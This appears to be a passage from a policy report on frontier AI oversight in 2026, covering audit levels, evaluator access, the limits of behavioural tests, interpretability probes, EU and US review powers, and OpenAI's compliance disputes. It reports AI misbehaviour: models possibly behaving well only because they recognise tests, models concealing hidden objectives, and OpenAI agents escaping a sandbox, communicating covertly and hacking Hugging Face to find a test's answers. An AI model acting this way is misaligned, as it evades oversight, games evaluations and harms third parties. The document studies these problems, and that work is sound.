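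The paper recommends Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026, it projected that Level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. It also projected that, only with heavy investment, Level 3 would be possible by early 2027 and Level 4 by late 2027. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in more auditing. Even so, the leading companies are large enough that the cost of auditing is a weak objection.

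METR's Frontier Risk Report falls between the first two levels. It covered whole companies, as a Level 2 audit would, but the assessment window was only a month and METR relied on the companies for much of its information. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could vary a lot, because the state's law entitles auditors to the material they reasonably need but does not adopt these levels.

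Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. For example, a July 2026 audit of Fable's biology filter would have been out of date by 7 August, when Anthropic replaced the filter.

To make auditors more independent, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. From Level 3 upwards, someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditors. A supervisory body like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies would check the AI auditors' work.

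### The security risks of access

Developers have a fair reason to limit access, since an evaluator could leak or misuse it. Hurel and colleagues set out these risks in a matrix for RUSI, a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Part of it looks like this:

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure |
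|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read its internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change its internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See the training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
| See test data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm and that the harm would be much harder to cause without it. The ratings don't measure how likely the harm is. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

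In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A leak would have been much less likely if Meta had kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers run their analyses there. Other precautions include recording everything an evaluator does and using computers that block file exports.

The matrix is useful because it separates kinds of access that developers might otherwise refuse together. For example, it gives them little reason to stop researchers from querying a released model. Querying gets a high rating for jailbreaks, but any paying customer can already do it. The matrix does not cover the risk of refusing access, which is that a dangerous ability might reach the public because no outsider had enough access to find it.

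Hurel and colleagues also focus on how people might use a model and largely set aside what it might do by itself. Anthropic's four incidents suggest that the second risk deserves more attention. The same evaluation partner had built all the tests involved, and nobody stole or leaked anything. The harm came from a badly isolated test of a model with its cyber safeguards off. A developer deciding whether to share a model without those safeguards should ask how well the evaluator can contain it, in addition to whether the evaluator can keep a secret.

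### Can tests of behaviour show that a model is safe?

Even an honest evaluator with plenty of time may be looking at the wrong evidence. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no behavioural test can show that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective throughout the tests gives the same answers as a model that never had one, so the evaluator can't use the results to tell them apart.

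Behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, such as writing a working exploit. They can also measure bias, or how well a model copes with unusual inputs. The problem is with using them to claim that something is absent.

The argument is correct for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. Suppose instead that it gives itself away in a proportion p of tests, and that a model with no hidden objective always passes. After n clean tests:

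odds of a hidden objective = earlier odds × (1 − p)ⁿ

If an evaluator initially thinks there's a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and each test would have a 1 percent chance of revealing it, then 300 clean tests reduce the evaluator's estimate to about 0.5 percent. If the tests can't reveal the objective, the estimate stays at 10 percent however many the evaluator runs.

Nobody knows p for a real model. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones. Clean results are therefore some evidence of safety, though nobody can say how much. This conclusion is weaker than Seth and Sankarapu's title suggests, but it's still a serious problem for a developer that wants to rule out a hidden objective.

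Models seem to recognise some tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely deceived anyone during testing but may have been honest only because it recognised the tests. Reading a model's reasoning text can help evaluators detect this, because models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but a model could also suspect one without writing it down.

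Tests may also make a model look worse than it would in ordinary use if it behaves recklessly because it thinks nothing is real. But if the test is connected to the internet, that behavior can affect real systems. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models treated real systems as part of a simulation.

Longer observation can catch some problems that a short review misses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before wider internal use, and that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute concludes that pre-release testing is necessary but that developers should rely more on gradual release, monitoring and repeated approval.

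Seth and Sankarapu are less convincing when they say SB 53 implicitly calls for evidence that independent evaluators can't get. The law mostly requires developers to describe and summarise their own assessments, and it doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden objective. SB 53 also has its own civil penalties, although they say it dropped those in the earlier SB 1047. They acknowledge that their coding of 21 laws and policies involves judgement, and that they checked only four against the original text.

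Their paper answers several objections, including that aviation and medicine also rely on tests that can't prove safety. They reply that physics and chemistry limit how an aircraft or a drug can fail, while nobody knows the equivalent limits for frontier AI.

Another objection is that regulators may not need to know a model's objectives if safeguards would stop it from doing serious harm. For example, a company could block an agent from copying its own weights and have another system check all its code. Seth and Sankarapu answer that whether safeguards would work is a separate question from what the model is like inside. They're right, but it may be the more practical question for now. METR could judge whether internal agents had the means to sustain a large rogue deployment without settling whether their objectives would lead them to start one.

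Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model as well. They propose three kinds of evidence:

- A **linear probe** is a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern in the model's internal values, such as one that appears when the model is being deceptive.
- **Activation patching** changes some of those values to see whether the behaviour changes too. This can show that a part of the model helps to cause the behaviour.
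- A **before-and-after comparison** checks whether the pattern appeared during safety training.

In one experiment, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. In another, teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had deliberately given a model. Teams with access to the model's data and tools for examining its internals did much better than a team without the data. This result is hard to interpret because the data may have helped the more successful teams as much as the tools did.

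Internal evidence can mislead as well. Researchers train a probe on known examples of deception, and a model with an unfamiliar objective might not resemble those examples. A developer could also train a model to pass the probe. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are immature, so they suggest a voluntary trial instead of a legal requirement. If the trial failed, they would want governments to ask developers for more modest claims.

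### Testing inside sealed hardware

A developer usually has to trust outside evaluators with a model's weights, its most valuable property, before they can look inside the model. The evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted even from the machine's owner, could protect both the weights and the questions.

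Schnabl and colleagues proposed "attestable audits" of this kind in 2025. The hardware confirms which model took which test without revealing the model or the questions. In general, such a test works like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator inspect the program that will run the test and agree to use it.
2. The developer encrypts the model's weights and the evaluator encrypts the questions. Only a sealed environment running the agreed program can decrypt them.
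3. The environment runs the test and calculates a hash of the program, the weights and the questions.
4. The chip signs a certificate with the hashes and the score, using a key that its manufacturer built in.
5. Anyone can check the signature. If the developer also serves the model to customers from sealed hardware, they can check that its hash matches the one on the certificate.

The last step would let users of a closed model such as Claude check which version they are getting.

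In the trial Seth and Sankarapu propose, a developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The evaluator would then try to reproduce the developer's internal evidence inside the sealed environment. An independent body could set the minimum standards, including how accurate the probe must be. The two sides would agree on a computing budget in advance, perhaps one day on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The evaluator would publish the outcome even if the evidence failed.

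Model size is the main practical limit. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and some patching are already feasible in sealed hardware for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. They say the extra computation is still prohibitive for models with more than 405 billion. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their sizes, but many are probably too large. Charnock and colleagues add that secure enclaves, a common form of this technology, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

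Anyone relying on the certificate must trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has learned to extract the chip's secrets, for instance by measuring how long its calculations take. At their highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The agreed program could also contain a mistake that both sides missed.

The certificate doesn't show whether the questions were good or whether the model recognised the test. It may not cover the filters around the model, unless they run inside the same environment. A developer could also test five versions of a model and publish only the best certificate, so the evaluator would need to keep a public count of runs.

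## What governments can inspect

Most outside evaluators can test a model only if its developer agrees. This is true even of the UK's AISI, a government body, which missed the early testing of Mythos 5.1. The European Union can now demand documents and access, and can fine a developer that refuses. The United States has a review process that is voluntary, at least on paper, and the White House has kept its rules secret.

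### The EU's power to demand documents and access

The AI Act gives the European Commission two main ways to inspect a general-purpose model. One, under *Article 91*, is to ask the developer for the documentation that the Act already requires and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

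The Commission can ask a developer for every test of a certain kind and fine it for leaving one out, which helps deter incomplete disclosure. Someone would still have to find out about the missing test, as with SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

The Commission can also have the model itself tested. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk to the EU. An evaluation would work roughly like this:

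1. The AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue", in which it asks the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. The office consults a board that represents the member states.
3. The Commission requests access to the model and states its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.
4. The AI Office tests the model, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do so.

The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It would learn little from source code alone, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. The article doesn't mention weights, model versions without filters or hidden reasoning text. The wording seems broad enough to cover them, but a developer could dispute what is "appropriate". The Act requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules for evaluations, which could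 settle the question.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The Commission's right to test a model comes from Article 92, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Some press reports cite the wrong article. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, for example, says that Article 55 lets regulators examine models. Article 55 sets out what developers must do, including testing their own models. Article 91 mentions Article 55 only because complying with it produces documents that the Commission can request.

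The AI Office may struggle to use this power often. The Next Web reports that the office began enforcement with a team of 36. The whole office had more than 125 staff in April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and could pay above the usual government rates, while the AI Office had rigid pay scales and took months to hire. The AI Office can bring in outside experts, but many of the best qualified work for developers or for evaluators that rely on developers' goodwill.

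### How ENISA got access to Mythos

The EU's first well-known attempt to get access to a restricted model began before these powers applied. In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Politico asked eight European national cybersecurity agencies about the model. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, The Decoder reports. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. AISI had already tested the model and published an assessment.

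Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic hadn't released Mythos on the market. Under EU guidelines, however, a developer's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU.

Political pressure grew in May. Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, called for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Three days later, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing.

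ENISA still couldn't use the model. According to a source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the EU first had to agree terms with Anthropic and arrange secure access. The American suspension in June, which barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, probably made access harder.

When the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, it said it would seek access to models if necessary. On 10 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Anthropic's selected partners had received the same model three months earlier (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). By then there was a newer version, 5.1, which Techzine notes ENISA did not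 get.

OpenAI was much quicker, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Astra was a newly released product while Mythos was still restricted to approved partners. But the Astra case shows that ENISA could start testing a frontier model quickly once a developer provided it.

The Mythos case is a doubtful example of the system that the AI Act was designed to create, although The Next Web calls it one of the first clear ones. Anthropic agreed in principle two months before the Commission could enforce anything, and ENISA was due to get access through the company's own partner programme. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" and did not mention a formal request under Article 92. The threat of such a request may have sped up the final weeks, but the Commission hasn't said so.

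A formal request under Article 92 of the EU AI Act would put the European Commission in a stronger position than a voluntary testing partner. A partner has to accept the developer's terms, and the developer can exclude it from testing the next release. Under Article 92, the Commission can set the deadline for access and fine a developer that misses it. This power will first be tested when a developer refuses access or disagrees with the EU about whether the Act covers a model.

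American controls could also complicate a European request. If the US government again barred foreigners from a model, a developer might have to choose between breaking an American order and paying a European fine. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the US review framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Which configuration did ENISA receive?

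Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which version of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing. Anthropic used that name for several versions with different safeguards lifted. ENISA was due to join Glasswing, so it probably received the version for cybersecurity partners, but this is a guess.

Suppose ENISA gives the model 100 hacking tasks and it completes 40. If the cyber safeguards were off, the result gives some idea of what an approved partner, or someone who had stolen the weights, could do. If the safeguards were on, some of the 60 failures may be blocked requests, and the model could complete many more tasks without them. Neither score would describe Fable, the version ordinary Europeans can use.

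The missing detail also affects comparisons between companies. If ENISA tested Mythos without filters and Astra with them, Mythos could look more dangerous even if the underlying models were equally good at hacking. A policymaker who saw only the two scores might restrict the wrong product.

The Commission could clear this up with one sentence naming the configuration. That would not help an attacker, because Anthropic has already described the main versions publicly.

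### The American review

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order told federal agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

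The order also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government work together to choose the partners that get early access.

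When a developer releases a model in stages, the government would get access before the partners, who would get it before the public. Commentators often describe the 30 days as a period before release, without saying whether they mean release to partners or to the public. In the earlier example, Alder's partners first used its Heron model in September, so the government could have been testing it in August, when California's SB 53 would not yet have required a public report.

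Since 2024, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, also on a voluntary basis, according to the James Madison Institute. The order goes further by giving the NSA a central role and involving the government in choosing a developer's early customers.

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Three unnamed people told Politico that the framework would not apply to open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) adds that these models were still less capable than the best American ones.

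That gap is a reasonable argument for reviewing closed models first. But a developer can't recall an open-weight model after release, so finding problems beforehand is especially valuable. Many leading open models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to show them to the NSA before launch, so the exemption matters most for American open-weight developers, who could have taken part.

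### Attempts to get the framework published

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that officials had shown it to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The organisations argued that this secrecy helps the biggest companies, because everyone else has to guess what the government wants.

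The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. It had asked for information about the framework, the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to Conner.

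On 30 October, the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of them. One is the seven-page AI framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order. The other 28 are emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access.

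The government said that publishing the records could gravely damage national security. It also cited commercial confidentiality, because the partners' names came from customer lists that companies had submitted. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether these reasons were valid.

In the list of withheld records, the messages about partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government had begun clearing companies' customers at least five weeks before it finished the framework. The list doesn't show how many requests the government refused.

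### How voluntary is the review?

The executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of AI models. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have done so without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt.

Critics say that the government got the same result through pressure. On 26 June, two weeks after the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". By 8 July, the government had reportedly approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer.

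The think tank often criticizes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the other side of American politics. The paper described the order as creating an involuntary approval system in practice and cited the same two cases.

OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 is good evidence that a large developer will delay a launch when the government asks. It is weaker evidence that the government coerced OpenAI, which might have agreed without pressure, perhaps because it shared the government's concerns. If companies always cooperate, courts may never decide whether the government could have forced them to.

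### The case for classified tests

A good test of a model's hacking ability may need to be secret. The NSA could include unfixed software flaws, or methods it has seen foreign intelligence services use, and publishing these would help attackers. Secrecy also helps stop developers from training their models on the questions.

The government could use such a test to compare models from different companies on the same tasks. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark showing when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold would be a stronger basis for review than President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. It adds that a mandatory system would need such a benchmark.

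Because the test is secret, outsiders can't check whether its questions are too easy or whether models recognise it and behave differently. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some experts may be able to spot mistakes, but the public wouldn't know whether anyone had checked for them.

### The case for public criteria

The government could keep its tests secret and still publish the rules for using them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compares the review with export controls on encryption. For decades, the government published the key lengths that triggered those controls, so companies knew which products were covered, but it kept its assessment methods classified.

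A similar rule for AI might cover any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The design of the test network would stay secret. The rule would be harder to apply than one based on key length, because a developer can count the bits in a key but has to run experiments to measure how well a model hacks. Even so, the rule would give developers a much better idea of what to expect than a secret definition would.

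Developers might aim just below a public threshold. That would be a problem if the threshold were an amount of computing power, since a developer could train a dangerous model with slightly less. It is less of a problem with a threshold for hacking ability, because a developer that deliberately kept its model below that level would be doing what the government wanted, provided the tests were accurate.

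De Mooy also proposes that the government publish how long a review can last, who can get early access and how a developer can appeal. About 100 organisations had early access in August, but there were no published criteria for choosing them, so a hospital or university that wanted to apply would not know how.

She proposes letting a developer release its model when the review period ends, unless the government cites a specific legal power and explains why it needs longer. This would prevent an open-ended delay, but it could also put reviewers under pressure if they found something worrying on day 29. The period should start only once reviewers have working access, or a developer could use up the time by being slow to provide it.

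### Three bills that would change the system

None of the three main proposals for federal regulation of frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so cases like California's investigation of OpenAI could probably continue.

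| Proposal | Main addition to current checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent organisations assess developers' safety measures | Revised House proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Senate proposal, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Discussion draft with one Republican backer, not law |

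The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the Act might work, though its sponsors have since revised it. Under that version, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations to assess the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

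To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining its tests and how it would get developers to correct problems. A licensed organisation would then judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough that the expected benefits of its models outweighed their catastrophic risks. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will only check whether a developer followed its own framework. The July text would also require large developers to have a yearly audit of that kind.

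The department would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. It could also make them too cautious, because they could lose their licence for approving a dangerous model but might not for delaying a safe one.

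The July text would close some of the gaps in SB 53. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. Catastrophic risk would include helping people develop cyber weapons, which SB 53's definition seems to leave out. A significant change in how a developer deploys a model could count as a "substantial modification", so removing an important filter might require a new report.

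The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would replace informal pressure with a legal requirement that developers could read and challenge. But the government would need enough experts to make these decisions quickly, and a review done only at launch would not cover the risks of internal use or later changes to safeguards.

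The SAFE AI Act would come closest to solving that problem. Evaluators who worked inside a company could see models that only its staff use and might hear about a failed test that the system card left out. After months alongside the staff, they could also start to adopt the company's point of view, though regular rotation between companies would help prevent this. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for several new generations of models at the current pace.

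These approaches could work together. Evaluators inside a company could check whether its records are complete, and licensed organisations could run tests that need specialist skills. This could give the government better evidence than the developer's summary when it decides whether to block a release.

### More for regulators, no more for the public

With any of these measures, officials could learn more about frontier models without the public learning anything. A secret review can still protect people, for example if it leads a developer to fix a dangerous flaw before launch. But if the government says nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it passed, whether it failed and the government allowed its release anyway, or whether anyone tested it at all.

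The US public may even have lost information. Days after Trump signed the order, his administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to De Mooy. When CAISI tested Fable's safeguards around the end of June, it was Anthropic that told the public the results were excellent. Developers have more reason to mention good government results than bad ones.

AISI's work shows that a government can publish more without giving away its methods. It reported how often Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network, and this was useful to policymakers but little help to anyone planning a real attack. Other governments could divide their information in a similar way:

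| Information | Could officials publish it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The number of reviews and how long they took | Yes, every year | Revealing an unannounced model if there are very few |
| The configuration tested and the type of access | Yes, at release | Very little |
| The outcome and any conditions | Usually, at release | Drawing attention to a weakness that still works |
| Overall success rates | Usually | Showing attackers which model to use |
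| Test questions, attack methods and unfixed flaws | No, or only after a long delay | Direct help to attackers |

So few companies build frontier models that a government report could inadvertently identify an unannounced one. If a report said the government had tested one unreleased model in March, competitors might guess whose it was. Officials could avoid this by waiting to publish until the developer had released or canceled the model.

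Regulators could also tell the public whether a developer's published claims match the evidence regulators have seen. The EU's AI Office, for example, could state that a published summary was consistent with the full report, without revealing anything else in the report. If the office found a serious mismatch, it could ask the developer to correct the summary before the office published its own statement.

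Officials may prefer to publish nothing, particularly after a mistake. De Mooy suggests requiring a reviewing authority that misses its reporting deadline to notify Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates government agencies from within. If it kept missing deadlines, its power to run reviews would expire unless Congress renewed it.

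## How far developers comply and how breaches come to light

Governments can now demand unpublished information from developers, but many checks on them still begin with someone reading the documents they publish. Researchers have tried to score these documents.

### What transparency scores measure

The best-known score is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team of researchers started in 2023. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, on subjects such as training data, risks and use after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the third edition, in December 2025. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

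Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The third edition used new indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. It also came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law made companies more open.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 as a standard for judging whether a system card gives enough detail to support its conclusions. It covers tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, the developer should explain how each test relates to a real threat, how the scoring worked, how hard testers tried to get the model to succeed, how well people did on the same questions, and what the result means. A card that met the standard would answer Mowshowitz's complaint that nobody outside Anthropic can tell which result would have crossed the company's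 biological risk threshold.

But a developer that invented its test results could do well on both measures, because they are based on whether a company states something clearly. Someone else has to check whether it is true.

### The missing risk tiers

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so outsiders can compare a company's promises with what it later does. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, does this for the major AI companies. In September 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year.

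The dispute concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which has been OpenAI's framework under SB 53 since May. It covers four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over a model. It describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for three of these risks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tier for any of the four risks.

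OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It had rated the models in the cards under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to severe risks. It gave Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity, "critical". The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

The accusation goes further than the text of the new framework. Forlini describes a commitment to give each new model a tier in every category. What OpenAI actually wrote is that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it did not expressly promise to publish them. The four categories also differ in how far the framework and SB 53 cover them:

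| Risk | Tiers in OpenAI's framework | Can it be a catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Not by itself |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Yes |

OpenAI has not defined tiers for harmful manipulation, so it had none to publish. Its omission of the tier for cyberattacks matters little, because readers can guess it from the "critical" rating that OpenAI did publish. That rating is close to the definition of Tier 3, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them.

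The serious gap concerns loss of control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, so it could argue that using them was not yet practicable. But it also states in its framework, without that qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If OpenAI made this estimate for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the result, whether or not it used the word "tier". If it made no estimate, it does not seem to have followed its framework.

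OpenAI's best defence may be that the summary is already in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) under another name. According to the change log, OpenAI expanded the card's alignment section on 9 September, six days after publication. It added an explanation of how one test relates to the Hugging Face incident and a warning that seeing no failures in tests does not establish that the model is reliable.

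A court might accept that as a summary, but readers would learn more if OpenAI said whether it thinks Astra fits Tier 2 of its scheme, Tier 3 or neither. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade many methods of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning. With a Tier 3 model, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control.

OpenAI could also have settled the matter by pointing to a separate transparency report that included the tiers, since its framework mentions such reports alongside system cards, but its spokesperson referred only to the system cards and safety frameworks. If the attorney general sued over the three releases and won, and the court counted one violation for each, the penalty would be at most $3 million.

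### An earlier dispute over wording

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* notes that this was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity. It argues that the Preparedness Framework therefore required extra safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended.

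OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. According to Fortune (2026), the company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

OpenAI may always have read the rule that way. But outsiders have little reason to trust a company's explanation of its own rule when it appears in the same document that reports a model's compliance. It would have been much better to fix the wording before testing the model.

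The Midas Project sees a pattern of companies setting aside safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Its examples should be taken seriously because readers can check them. But the group looks for violations, so its examples don't give a fair estimate of how often companies keep their promises.

The new framework has also changed which of OpenAI's promises are legally enforceable. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements, while its Frontier Governance Framework covers specific legal duties. In the September dispute, OpenAI could therefore show more easily that it had applied the voluntary framework than the binding one.

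### Promises that outsiders cannot check

The Midas Project compared a framework with some system cards, which required no access to any model. Anyone can repeat the comparison in an afternoon.

This method catches omissions and contradictions, but usually not false statements. If OpenAI had written "Loss of control: Tier 1" in the Astra card, the Midas Project could not have complained about a missing tier, even if the correct tier was Tier 2.

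Developers can break some promises without leaving any public trace. In the same framework, OpenAI states that it runs models in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, with "restricted egress by default", meaning the models have limited connections to the outside. In June, a reader could not test this claim or compare it with a second document. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the sandbox and attacked another company.

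### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

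Estimates of the number of agents involved vary. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites the state's figure of about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says roughly 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate. Both figures could be right, since some agents may have communicated without attacking anything.

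KQED reports that Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had far better access to the agents than anyone else, including their reasoning text and action logs. Hugging Face is a technology company that could recognise a break-in and had a good reason to investigate it. If the agents had attacked a small business with no security staff, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer, and OpenAI might not have known that it had anything to disclose.

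### Why California did not count it as a critical safety incident

California said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack fits none of them easily:

| Kind of incident | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
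|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | The known harm was to servers and datasets, and nobody was reported hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | The known damage was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
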